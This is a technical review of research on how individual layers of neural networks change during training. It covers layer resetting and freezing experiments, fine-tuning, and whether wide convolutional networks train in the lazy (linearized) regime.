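Lan and colleagues also found that layers learn at the same moments. The steps on which one layer lowered the loss most were often the same for other layers, and these matches were far more common than when the researchers shifted each layer's record by a step or two. This is compatible with the finding that features settle from the input upward, which concerns whole epochs, but it means that early layers don't simply finish learning before later ones begin.

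When Lan and colleagues froze the last layer of the ResNet-20 at its random starting weights, the other layers contributed less, but the final training and test losses still improved. Freezing the first layer instead left performance about the same, even though that layer's weights had moved during normal training. Freezing removed the layer's harmful contribution, but its neighbours also contributed less, which offset the gain.

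## What happens when layers are reset or frozen

Lan and colleagues froze layers to test whether a network needs a layer to change at all, which cannot be learned from measuring how far the layer moves. Freezing holds a layer at its starting weights throughout training, so the other layers can compensate. Resetting means returning a layer to its starting weights after training and testing the network without retraining, so the other layers cannot adapt.

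Resetting a layer and freezing it can give opposite results, even in the one-neuron network f = a·w·x. The network starts at a = 2 and w = 1, and its target at x = 1 is 3.

| | Later weight a | Early weight w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training both | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.08 |
| Early weight reset | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Later weight reset | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Both reset | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Early weight frozen, later weight trained | 3 | 1 | 3 |
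| Later weight frozen, early weight trained | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

Resetting the early weight undoes most of the training, even though the network could have reached its target with that weight frozen throughout. If resetting a layer hurts performance, the rest of the trained network relies on that layer's change, but the task may not need it. Training with the layer frozen tests whether the task requires the change.

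Neither test detects laziness, because a network can depend heavily on a layer that trains lazily. In the version with 100 neurons, which is almost exactly linear in its weights, no early weight moved by more than 4 percent, but resetting the early weights also takes the output back to 2.2.

### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers by gradient descent with momentum, and saved the weights before training and after every epoch. They then reset one layer at a time and measured the error on new images. In a second test, they gave the layer fresh random weights from the same distribution. They call a layer "ambient" if resetting it does almost no harm and "critical" if it does a lot. (The journal version, by Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022), replaces "ambient" with "robust".)

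The first network tested had three hidden layers of 256 units and an output layer, and it learned to classify MNIST digits. Replacing the trained weights in any one layer with new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights also severely reduced accuracy, but resetting any one of the other layers had little effect.

A layer's starting weights contain no information about digits, so they can only work better than fresh random weights if the trained network still depends on that particular random draw. The upper layers must therefore have kept much of their original pattern. The difference between the two tests is better evidence that a layer has stayed near its starting point than a small distance between its starting and trained weights, because it reflects what the network computes.

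Zhang and colleagues doubt that larger gradients explain why the first layer is critical. Gradients can grow on their way back from the output and move the early weights further. If this were the cause, the damage from resetting would fall gradually from layer to layer, but it dropped sharply after the first. The distances the layers had moved did not match the pattern of damage either.

The width formulas may partly explain this. In the standard parameterization, each layer's share of the initial NTK is roughly proportional to its number of inputs, which is 784 pixels for the first layer and 256 units for each of the others. The first layer would then account for about half of the early change in the output, and each other layer for a sixth. But the upper layers' shares would rise with width, so resetting them should do more harm in wider networks, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that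 it did less. They interpret this to mean that a wide network has enough spare capacity to solve an easy task by training its first layer and using the rest as random projections. The trend was the same but weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task.

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, more layers were critical. These were again the early ones, while the later layers could be reset.

### Residual networks

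In residual networks, critical layers appeared at all depths. These networks are divided into stages, with the image size halving and the number of channels doubling from one stage to the next. Most blocks have a shortcut that passes their input on unchanged, but the first block of a stage can't have one because its input and output differ in shape. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each stage as a small network, with the critical layers near its start.

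The ambient residual blocks also tolerated fresh random weights, unlike the ambient layers of the digit network. Zhang and colleagues think that the shortcut carries most of the signal, so the block's own contribution hardly matters. If so, a successful reset does not show that the block kept its starting pattern. On the harder ImageNet task, many of these blocks became critical, especially in the small ResNet-18.

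The following test error rates compare resetting blocks with freezing or removing them. The "reset" column gives the average and standard deviation over all blocks except the first in each stage, with one block reset at a time. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues froze or removed all of those blocks together before training.

| Dataset | Network | Normal training | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
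|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77 ± 1.38% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 8.87 ± 0.50% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74 ± 0.39% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54 ± 5.36% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 32.78% | 33.84 ± 2.10% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42 ± 1.55% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

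All three networks have the same errors after removal because the same small network remains. In the standard designs, the frozen blocks make up 12 of the 16 in ResNet-50 and 46 of the 50 in ResNet-152. ResNet-152 therefore lost only 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with nearly all of its blocks at random weights.

On ImageNet, ResNet-152 lost four points of accuracy when the blocks were frozen and nearly ten when they were removed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random layers are useful on the harder task. This fits the results for the two deeper networks, but ResNet-50 did better with the blocks removed than with them frozen on both datasets.

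### Resetting several layers together

In a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers, every layer above the first was ambient, meaning it could be reset to its starting weights alone, but resetting all of these layers together ruined the network's performance. Resetting every other layer worked much better, as did resetting alternate blocks in ResNet-152. With a suitable choice of layers, about half could be reset together.

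A layer's training can therefore be useful even if resetting that layer doesn't increase classification error. If five layers each supply a fifth of the correct class's lead over the others, the network can lose any one of those contributions and still classify correctly, but not all five. Resetting one layer shrinks the lead without changing the classification error, so measuring only the error misses the layer's contribution.

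Freezing many blocks did far less harm than resetting them together, as one would expect from the one-neuron example. Resetting the first layer badly damaged the digit network, yet the ResNet-20 of Lan and colleagues performed about as well with its first layer frozen at random weights. These are different networks, but both results could hold even in the same network, because later layers can learn to use random filters if those filters are there from the start of training.

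### Distance is a poor guide to importance

Zhang and colleagues compared the damage from resetting each layer with two measures of how far its weights had moved. One was the Frobenius distance divided by the square root of the number of weights, which gives the typical movement of a single weight. The other was the largest movement of any weight in the layer.

In VGG-16, the later layers could be reset with little damage, even though their largest movements were big. Their typical movement was smaller than that of the critical early layers, so typical movement did match the damage from resetting. In ResNet-50, critical layers had moved only slightly further than ambient ones, and with batch normalization and weight decay even that relationship became unclear. In the digit network, neither the largest nor the typical movement matched the damage.

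*The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2019) repeated the test on a ResNet-18, resetting single convolutional layers instead of whole blocks. Most layers could be reset with little effect, but a few were critical, including one in the first block of the second stage. The spectral norm of the change in a layer's weights did not separate the two groups either. Training with Adam gave a similar pattern, as did using a different initialization.

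When they reset a non-critical layer, the features of the whole network also stayed similar to those before the reset, so the layer's training had contributed little to the features.

Since distance alone does not identify critical layers, Chatterji and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the distance a layer can travel back:

1. Move the layer's weights in a straight line from their trained values W_T toward their starting values W₀. At each point the weights are (1 − α)W₀ + αW_T, where α falls from 1 to 0.
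2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights, and check that the average training error stays below a chosen limit.
3. Among all the values of α and σ up to 1 that pass, find the smallest value of α²‖W_T − W₀‖²/σ². This is the layer's criticality.

Suppose two layers have both moved a distance of 10. The first can return to α = 0.1 and tolerates noise of 0.1, so its criticality is 0.01 × 100/0.01 = 100. The second can only return to α = 0.8 and tolerates noise of 0.05, so its criticality is 0.64 × 100/0.0025 = 25,600, which is 256 times as high.

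### How the training method changes the pattern

Zhang and colleagues trained the networks in their main experiments without batch normalization or weight decay, which made the networks less accurate than usual. ResNet-50 had an error of about 35 percent on ImageNet, compared with 25 percent with both. The contrast between critical and ambient layers remained clear when they repeated the test on ResNet-50 with each addition and on VGG-16 with weight decay.

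Oddly, in some of the ResNet-50 networks in these repeats, for many layers, a reset to the starting weights hurt performance less than a reset to the weights after the first epoch. On CIFAR-10, a few layers had moved very far during that epoch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early training causes drastic changes, which later training partly undoes.

Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, compared fifty ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet by different methods. They replaced the weights of one layer at a time with new random values, left the batch normalization alone, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. This measure can detect damage that doesn't affect accuracy.

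Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the weights of individual layers with fresh random ones. The first convolutional layer and the final classifier were critical in every network, but no layer was unimportant in all of them. Replacing one convolutional layer in the third stage changed the predictions by 36 percent of the maximum on average, but by 95 percent in a network trained with PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the training images. Modern training recipes made early layers more important and later ones less so. A layer's importance therefore doesn't depend only on its position. Because the new weights were not the ones each layer started with, the results don't show which layers had stayed close to their starting points.

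### The weights that move most

The experiments so far treat each layer as a unit, but Li and Banerjee (2021) looked at individual weights in *Experiments with Rich Regime Training for Deep Learning*. They report that most weights change little while a small number change considerably. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 10,000 MNIST digits, ranked all the weights by how far they had moved, and reset some of them.

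Resetting only the 0.1 percent of weights that had moved most lowered accuracy at every width. Accuracy was usually lowest when about 10 percent were reset, and in wide networks it partly recovered as more were reset. Evidently, a mixture of trained and starting weights can work worse than the starting weights alone.

They also did the reverse, keeping the most active weights and resetting the rest. In a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, keeping about 10 percent of the trained weights was enough to recover full accuracy. With four hidden layers of 5,000 units, less than 10 percent was enough.

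The network with four hidden layers has about 79 million weights, 95 percent of them between hidden layers. The first layer has 5 percent and the output layer 0.06 percent, so the most active 0.1 percent of weights could include the entire output layer. Li and Banerjee did not report which layers the most active weights came from.

To find out where the active weights are, they switched to a different definition of "active". After each epoch they computed the gradient on the whole training set, marked the weights with the largest absolute gradients (the top 1, 10 or 30 percent) as active, and counted how often each weight was marked.

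The active weights were spread across all layers in narrow networks but concentrated in the first layer in wide ones. In wide fully connected networks, they were also concentrated in the last layer. Convolutional networks with two or four hidden layers showed the same shift toward the first layer on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

This seems to contradict the width formulas, in which the first layer of a wide network moves least. The initialization may explain part of it. Li and Banerjee used Xavier initialization, which sets the variance of each weight in proportion to one over the layer's inputs plus outputs. Widening the hidden layers therefore shrinks the first layer's starting weights, even though it still has only 784 inputs, and this shrinks the features it passes on. A weight's gradient is its input multiplied by the backward signal. The first layer still receives full-size pixels,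 while the hidden layers receive the smaller features. Ignoring constants, the first layer's gradients at the start of training should be larger than a hidden layer's by a factor of √(1 + n/784), where n is the width, which gives 1.1 for 100 units and 2.7 for 5,000. The last layer's gradients should be larger still, because the backward signal reaches it before passing through the small output weights.

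Large gradients also don't guarantee large movements. Li and Banerjee trained the MNIST networks with Adam, which divides out much of the gradient's size. They used an unusually high learning rate of 0.1. Weights between layers of 5,000 units start at about 0.01, so a single step could move a weight by ten times its initial size.

### Training only some of the layers

Li and Banerjee then trained only selected layers and froze the others at random weights. They used two small VGG networks without batch normalization, VGG-5 for MNIST and VGG-11 for CIFAR-10.

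| Layers trained | VGG-5 on MNIST | VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First and last only | Almost as accurate as full training | More early layers needed |
| A suitable group at each end | Within 2 points | Almost as accurate as full training |
| Last few only | Within 2 points if three or four layers | Poor |
| All except first and last | Within 2 points | Within 5 points |

Random early filters were good enough on digits, but on photographs they were good enough only when the layers directly above them could learn. The last row again shows that freezing the first layer can do fairly little harm.

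They also tested how often the early layers need to move. In these runs, VGG-11's last layer trained in every epoch, while other layers trained only in a random selection of epochs. The table gives accuracy on new images, starting either from random weights or from weights already trained on ImageNet:

| Other layers trained | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| All, in every epoch | 90.8% | 90.9% |
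| All, in half of the epochs | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| All, in a tenth of the epochs | 79.8% | 89.2% |
| First four, in half of the epochs | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| First four, in a tenth of the epochs | 76.3% | 84.9% |

Training all the other layers in only a tenth of the epochs reduced performance by 11 points when the network started from random weights, but by less than 2 points when it started from ImageNet weights. Early layers that already have good filters need little further change. However, the experiment does not isolate the early layers, because the middle layers also trained less often.

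Other researchers have frozen layers to save computation. *Learn&Drop* (2026) reports that freezing or dropping layers while training convolutional networks barely reduced accuracy. For VGG networks, freezing shortened training by only 3.5 percent on average, while dropping layers shortened it by 63 percent.

### Choosing layers when the task changes

Fine-tuning, in which a trained network learns a new task, gives a direct test of which layers need to change. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained one block at a time and froze the rest. When they added blur, noise and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 photographs, training only the first block gave 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 79.9 percent for training the whole network. When they swapped the class labels, training only the last layer worked best, giving 93.8 percent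 accuracy, compared with 85.9 percent for the whole network.

Early layers have to adapt to corrupted images because corruption changes the pixels but not what the objects are. Swapping labels leaves the images unchanged, so only the final step, which maps features to labels, has to change. When the new task has few examples, training the other layers as well can damage features that were already useful.

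Lee and colleagues also tested whether a relative measure can identify the right layers to fine-tune. They divided the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights, and gave layers with a larger ratio a higher learning rate. This matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven main tasks. But with swapped labels it reached only 87.7 percent accuracy, well below the result of fine-tuning only the best single layer.

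Recent work on transformers also finds that the layers that change most need not be the ones whose changes most improve the model. In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined language models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Reinforcement learning changed the weights in the first and last layers much more than another training method did. But when they copied trained changes into the original model, those from the middle layers improved its reasoning most.

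*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports the largest changes in the middle layers of models that process images and text. Freezing those layers during reinforcement learning raised the reasoning score from 34 to 38 but lowered the vision score from 33 to 25. The paper concludes that changes in the late layers are necessary, but the evidence is weak because freezing them left the reasoning score at 34. In robot control, *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) found that training one layer of the part that generates actions worked about as well as training the whole model. All these models started from trained weights, so the results provide little evidence about how far layers move from a random start.

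### Why the reported patterns differ

The results for image networks seem to conflict. Agrawal and colleagues found the least change in early layers, while the resetting experiments found early layers critical and Li and Banerjee found them the most active. But these studies measured different things:

| Study | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Relative weight change per epoch | Lower in early layers than in middle ones |
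| Zhang and colleagues, VGG-16 | Typical distance moved by one weight | Larger in early layers |
| Zhang and colleagues, VGG networks | Damage from resetting | Larger in early layers |
| Li and Banerjee, wide networks | How often a weight's gradient is among the largest | Highest in the first layer, and in the last if fully connected |

Layers can rank in opposite orders by relative and absolute change, as they did in Leutenegger's network. With He initialization, a first-layer weight in a VGG network has a typical starting size of √(2/27), or 0.27, because each filter has 27 inputs. A weight in a late layer with 512 input channels starts at √(2/4608), or 0.021. If the early weight moves by 0.03 and the late one by 0.01, the early weight has moved three times as far. Relative to their starting sizes, the early weight has changed by 11 percent and the late one by 48 percent.

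Gradient counts differ from both kinds of distance. A weight whose gradient is large in every epoch but keeps changing sign is active by Li and Banerjee's definition, yet it may still end up near its starting point. Relative weight change can be low in most epochs even for a layer that moved far in the first few.

The size of a change is also a poor predictor of its effect, so an early layer can have low relative weight change and still be critical.

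The studies also differed in that Agrawal and colleagues used batch normalization and weight decay in their ResNet-18 and VGG-19, while the main resetting experiments used neither. Both techniques affect a layer's measured movement more directly than they affect the outcome of a reset.

Researchers have tested only some of these explanations. The repeats on ResNet-50 make it unlikely that the missing normalization and decay caused the pattern of critical layers, and the comparisons of distance with reset damage confirm that movement is a poor guide to importance. Dividing by the starting weights necessarily affects the measured change, but how much this contributed to Agrawal and colleagues' results is unknown because they did not report absolute movements. Li and Banerjee did not check whether the weights with frequent large gradients also moved furthest, and they did not vary the initialization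 rule. None of these studies measured relative weight change, distance from initialization and reset damage in the same network, although a training run with saved weights would be enough to do so.

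## Whether wide convolutional networks train lazily in practice

If a whole convolutional network trains lazily, its early layers do too, and their small weight changes need no separate explanation. Researchers mainly test whether a network trains lazily by comparing it with its linearization or the equivalent kernel regression. They compare either final accuracy or outputs throughout training.

If an ordinary network and its linearized version differ greatly in accuracy after both have trained for long enough under comparable conditions, the ordinary network did not stay close to its linearization. Similar accuracies are much weaker evidence that it did, because two models can classify equally well using different features.

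### VGG and ResNet under lazy training

Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a plain convolutional network without batch normalization, on CIFAR-10. They subtracted the network's initial output from its current output and multiplied the difference by a factor s, which makes training lazy when s is large. They tried eight values of s, from 1 (ordinary training) to 10 million. Each run used the squared loss divided by s², momentum of 0.9, batches of 128 images and a learning rate that started at 1 and fell over 70 epochs.

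Accuracy dropped considerably as s grew and then levelled off, which suggests that the network had reached its linearization. They also measured the share of ReLU units that were on for the same test images before and after training. They regard a share close to 100 percent as a strong sign that a network has stayed near its linearization.

Because the theory predicts lazy training in wide networks, they then repeated the comparison with eight times as many channels in VGG-11 and seven times as many in ResNet-18. This time they used cross-entropy loss and batches of eight images. The best initial learning rate was 0.01 for ordinary training and 1 for linearized training with s set to 10 million.

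| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The standard VGG-11 has 64 channels in its first layer and 512 in its last, and the wide version has eight times as many, from 512 to 4,096. Even at that width, the ordinary network ended up far from its linearization. Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with a standard initialization become lazy as the width of every layer goes to infinity, but they claim that the wide networks that perform well are far from that limit.

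### Why the linearized networks could not fit their training data

The low training accuracies are odd because a linearized network has far more weights than training images, so it should be able to fit every label. Chizat and colleagues traced the failure to the neural tangent kernel (NTK): the network learns extremely slowly along some of the kernel's directions.

Gradient descent on a linear model multiplies the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix by 1 − ηλ per step, where λ is the eigenvalue and η the learning rate. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, limits η because training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ_max. If η = 1/λ_max, the error along the top eigenvector disappears in one step, but the error along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 5,000 times smaller takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

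Chizat and colleagues computed the kernel of VGG-11 on 500 images with ten outputs each, which gives 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times as large as the rest, which fell off roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern, so it seems to come from the network rather than the photographs. By that pattern, the smallest eigenvalue would be several thousand times smaller than the largest. The 70-epoch runs had about 27,000 steps, at a falling learning rate, to fit 50,000 images.

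The accuracies in the table therefore reflect two effects, because the linearized networks had fixed features and had not finished learning from them. Fixed features alone don't limit accuracy to 60 percent. Chizat and colleagues cite two other methods with fixed features, one using random features, which reached 84.2 percent, and one using a hand-designed image transform, which reached 82.3 percent. The difference in training accuracy is still good evidence that the ordinary networks were not lazy, since they fitted images that their linearizations could not fit in a practical amount of time.

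### Exact kernels for infinitely wide networks

Kernel regression avoids slow training by solving for the final predictions directly. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) gave the first efficient way to compute the exact NTK of a convolutional network with infinitely many channels. On CIFAR-10, this kernel came within about 6 percentage points of the corresponding finite network without batch normalization. Chizat and colleagues give its accuracy as 77.4 percent without data augmentation, almost 16 points above their linearized VGG-11. They note, however, that the kernel is based on a specially designed architecture and avoids the problem of slow directions.

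Augmenting the data greatly increases the computation a kernel needs. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 already require a table of 2.5 billion kernel values, and adding a mirror image of each would raise that to 10 billion. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) avoids part of this computation with local average pooling, which builds the effect of small image shifts into the kernel. The paper also passes the images through a preliminary convolutional layer whose filters are random image patches. With mirrored images added, its best kernel reached 89 percent accuracy, matching AlexNet.

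This result has little bearing on the NTK, because the 89 percent kernel describes an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer trains and the hidden layers keep their random weights. A classifier can therefore do well on CIFAR-10 without training any hidden layer by gradient descent. The wide VGG-11 reached 89.7 percent after ordinary training, with features that must have been quite different. So a fixed kernel's good score does not prove that trained networks behave like fixed kernels.

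### A wide network that follows its linearization

Lee and colleagues directly compared the outputs of networks and their linearizations and found much closer agreement. Their largest test used a wide residual network with 1,024 channels in every layer and the whole CIFAR-10 training set. They trained both the network and its linearization with the squared loss, momentum of 0.9 and batches of eight images. The two models stayed close in their outputs for individual images, their loss and their accuracy.

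The learning rate was 1 in the NTK parameterization, which at this width corresponds to about 0.001 in the standard parameterization, a small rate for a convolutional network. Their theorem for fully connected networks also requires a rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel.

They also found that a network's own kernel at initialization predicts the network better than the exact infinite-width kernel does. This is because the kernel of a network of width n differs from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√n at initialization, and training changes it by only about 1/n. Ignoring constants, these are 3 percent and 0.1 percent at n = 1,024. The exact kernels of the previous section may therefore miss something about a finite network even when that network is lazy.

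The error of the linearization fell as networks got wider but rose with the number of training examples, so a width that is enough for a few hundred images may not be enough for 50,000. The error was also larger with cross-entropy than with the squared loss. Outputs settle at their targets under the squared loss, but some keep growing under cross-entropy, and if the network and its linearization already differ when this steady growth begins, the gap becomes much larger.

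Lee and colleagues conclude that a surprising number of realistic networks may operate in the linearized regime. Their experiment shows that a real convolutional architecture can do so on a full dataset. However, the agreement between the network and its linearization depended on a large width and a small learning rate, so the experiment does not establish whether networks operate in this regime as people usually train them.

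### The boundary between the two regimes

Geiger and colleagues mapped the boundary of lazy training by varying the width h and the output factor α. They subtracted the initial output, as in the first experiment of Chizat and colleagues. In their fully connected networks, the results depended almost entirely on the product α√h. When this product was well above 1, training was lazy and the relative change in the NTK was about 1/(α√h). When it was around 1, the change in the NTK was about as large as the initial NTK.

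With α fixed at 1, widening a network makes it lazier, but slowly:

| Width h | α√h when α = 1 | Relative kernel change, constants left out | α at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

When α√h was 1,000 or more, the test error matched that of a kernel frozen at initialization. A network with α = 1 would need a million units per layer to reach 1,000, although its error might come close to the frozen kernel's at a much smaller width.

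Fully connected networks often did better when trained lazily. Networks with three hidden layers made fewer errors when lazy on 10,000 images from each of several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits and letters. The exception was a set of digits compressed to ten numbers per image, where a network with five hidden layers did better when it learned features.

For convolutional networks, the result depended on the dataset. Geiger and colleagues used four hidden layers, a smooth version of ReLU, a hinge loss (which stops penalizing an image once the network classifies it with enough margin) and Adam. Feature learning gave the lower error when networks sorted CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. On Fashion-MNIST, neither regime was clearly better, and a narrow range of intermediate α worked best. The experiments show that better performance under lazy training is a real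 possibility in practice, but the networks and training sets were too small to show which regime suits a large convolutional network.

Even deep in the feature-learning regime, training starts out lazy. Geiger and colleagues found that the dynamics remain linear until a time proportional to α√h, roughly when the loss has fallen by half. After that, the kernel changes substantially. In their fully connected networks, kernel regression with the NTK from the end of training gave essentially the same test error as the trained network, so the final kernel captured nearly everything the network had learned that helped it generalize.

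### The first few epochs

Fort and colleagues' convolutional networks left the lazy regime very quickly. Their main network was a ResNet-20, which has only 16 to 64 channels per layer in its standard design, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. The NTK changed quickly in the first few epochs and then more slowly. With a constant learning rate, the NTK also slowed down and then kept changing at a slow, steady speed, so the slowdown was not just a result of lowering the rate.

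To find out when the kernel becomes useful, they trained the network normally up to some epoch and only its linearization from there:

- Linearizing at the random start gave the ordinary NTK, and the highest error.
- Linearizing after three or four epochs reduced the error to a third or less.
- Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs matched the error of a network trained normally for all 200.

The comparison slightly favours the linear models, because Fort and colleagues stopped training each one when its test error was lowest. This can't explain the threefold improvement, since the linearization at the random start had the same advantage.

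A small learning rate alone does not make a narrow network lazy. Fort and colleagues tested whether large learning rates were the only reason for the departure from the initial kernel. They continued training the ordinary network at the lowest rate that would still converge within 1,000 epochs. It did better than the linear model if the switch came in the first few epochs, but not if it came later.

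During the same early period, the order of the training batches had a lasting effect. When the researchers copied a network in its first two or three epochs and trained the copies on differently shuffled batches, the copies ended up in separate low-error regions of weight space. Copies made later ended up in the same region, and the network's advantage over its linearization disappeared at about the same point in training.

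Fort and colleagues report similar results for other convolutional networks. They also tested a six-layer network with 32 to 128 channels, trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, and a WideResNet four times as wide as the basic design. A ResNet-20 trained with Adam, without batch normalization or weight decay, showed the same early advantage over its linearization.

These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, because the networks and settings were so different:

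| | Lee and colleagues | Fort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Wide residual network | ResNet-20 |
| Channels per layer | 1,024 | 16 to 64 |
| Learning rate, standard parameterization | About 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Behaviour | Follows its initial linearization | Leaves it within a few epochs |

The two studies differ in both width and learning rate, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The low-rate test suggests that width matters, and the theory of wide networks suggests that the learning rate does too.

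Geiger and colleagues' finding that training starts out linear is also compatible with Fort and colleagues' observation that the kernel improves before the first epoch ends. An epoch on CIFAR-10 typically takes hundreds of steps, so a linear phase could last for dozens of steps without showing up in measurements taken once per epoch.

The slow, steady change later in training is harder to interpret because some of it could come from rotational equilibrium, in which weights keep rotating even when the network learns nothing new. But the kernel's accuracy keeps improving until epoch 30 or later, which must reflect learning, since random rotation would not make the kernel better at classifying images.

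### Widening a network without making it lazy

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, found that making networks wider need not reduce feature learning. We would expect a reduction if ordinary networks were approaching the lazy limit. They trained residual networks of different widths with cross-entropy loss under μP, the parameterization that keeps feature change independent of width. In most experiments, they trained on each image only once.

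On CIFAR-5m, a dataset of five million images similar to those of CIFAR-10, networks with 128 channels per layer behaved almost exactly like much wider ones for a whole pass through the data. Their loss curves and their outputs on individual test images matched. On ImageNet, networks needed about 512 channels to agree closely with wider ones over four passes. Both widths are common in practice.

Sufficiently wide lazy networks also agree with each other, so agreement across widths does not by itself show feature learning. Vyas and colleagues therefore examined the values entering the nonlinearity in the last block of a ResNet-18. These values followed a bell curve before training. After training, their distribution had shifted and was clearly no longer a bell curve, and it had changed in the same way at every width. The behaviour the networks shared across widths therefore included feature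 learning.

Vyas and colleagues say that networks in the NTK parameterization lack this consistency. The likely reason is that α is fixed in that parameterization, so the product α√h grows with width and wider networks are lazier. Networks of different widths are therefore in slightly different regimes. Under μP, α shrinks as 1/√h, so the product stays the same.

On ImageNet and in language modelling, however, narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on, so the width needed to match the infinite-width limit increased with training time. Averaging many narrow networks reduced the random differences between them, but the average still did worse than one wide network. When the networks saw the same images repeatedly, their training losses no longer converged as width increased. A network with 128 channels therefore approximates an infinitely wide one well only on fairly easy tasks.

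### Width, laziness and forgetting

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) tested both parameterizations on the same convolutional architecture in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Previous researchers disagreed about whether wider networks forget less, and Graldi, Breccia and colleagues traced the disagreement to laziness.

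The experiment used a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, divided into five tasks of two classes each, with five epochs per task. The network had batch normalization and was trained by gradient descent without momentum or weight decay. Wider networks forgot less in the NTK parameterization, but width made no difference under μP. Width seems to help by making the network lazier, since features that hardly change can't easily be overwritten.

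Graldi and colleagues could also change the amount of feature learning without changing the width, by means of a factor γ₀. It divides the network's output, and the learning rate grows with its square. A value of 1 gives ordinary μP, and smaller values make training lazier. They set up both parameterizations to coincide at a width of 64 channels, which allows a direct conversion:

1. At width n, their μP network divides its output by γ₀√(n/64) and multiplies the learning rate by the square of that number.
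2. The NTK parameterization does neither, so the two are identical when γ₀√(n/64) = 1.
3. At n = 4,096, this gives γ₀ = 1/8.

Widening a network 64-fold in the NTK parameterization therefore makes it exactly as lazy as dividing γ₀ by eight at the larger width would. The widening raises Geiger's product α√h from 8 to 64.

In networks with 4,096 channels, features changed little below a certain value of γ₀ and much more above it, and forgetting rose sharply in the same range. The authors suspect that learning rates too high for the richer settings may have made this transition more abrupt. After all five tasks, average accuracy was best at γ₀ of about 0.1, regardless of width. When the network trained on all ten classes together, more feature learning was better across the whole range of γ₀. So laziness helped because the tasks kept changing, not because it produced better features.

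In the NTK parameterization, training longer on each task also changed the networks' features more and reduced the protection that width gave against forgetting, so a network that is effectively lazy after five epochs can stop being lazy by fifty.

Graldi and colleagues treat PyTorch's default settings as equivalent to the NTK parameterization, and use this to explain why wider networks forgot less in earlier studies. The two start from the same distribution of functions. But, as the width formulas showed, a wider network in the standard parameterization becomes lazy only if its learning rate shrinks fast enough, and under cross-entropy the best learning rate often doesn't shrink that fast. Their own experiments don't depend on this equivalence, unlike the claim that widening a default network makes it lazier.

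### Lazy training from a trained start

The lazy description seems to work better once a network has learned useful features. In another experiment, Graldi and colleagues divided Tiny ImageNet into five tasks of 40 classes each. After the first task, the network was effectively lazy, with its features changing little even at settings that allowed a great deal of feature learning. With only two classes per task, the features kept changing. Presumably, 40 classes were varied enough for the network to learn features that also suited the later tasks.

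This resembles the result of Fort and colleagues, whose linear models did as well as the full network if they started from weights that had trained for 30 to 90 epochs. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is also close to linear. All these linearizations are around trained weights. A layer can be lazy in this sense and still be far from its random initialization, so the results do not support the idea that early layers stay near it. They fit better with the possibility that early layers change quickly and then settle.

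Linearized networks are also useful as theoretical models. Simon and colleagues list several things these models explain, including how architecture affects which functions a network learns easily, how error falls with more data, and double descent, in which error rises and then falls again as a model grows.

### Whether anyone has tested the layers separately

All of these studies judge laziness mainly by the behaviour of the whole network. Lee and colleagues remark that some layers of modern networks may be far from the linearized regime, but they did not test individual layers. They also note that their results fit the finding that many layers can be reset to their starting weights without much harm to performance. However, the resetting experiments showed that a layer that can be reset this way has not necessarily trained lazily.

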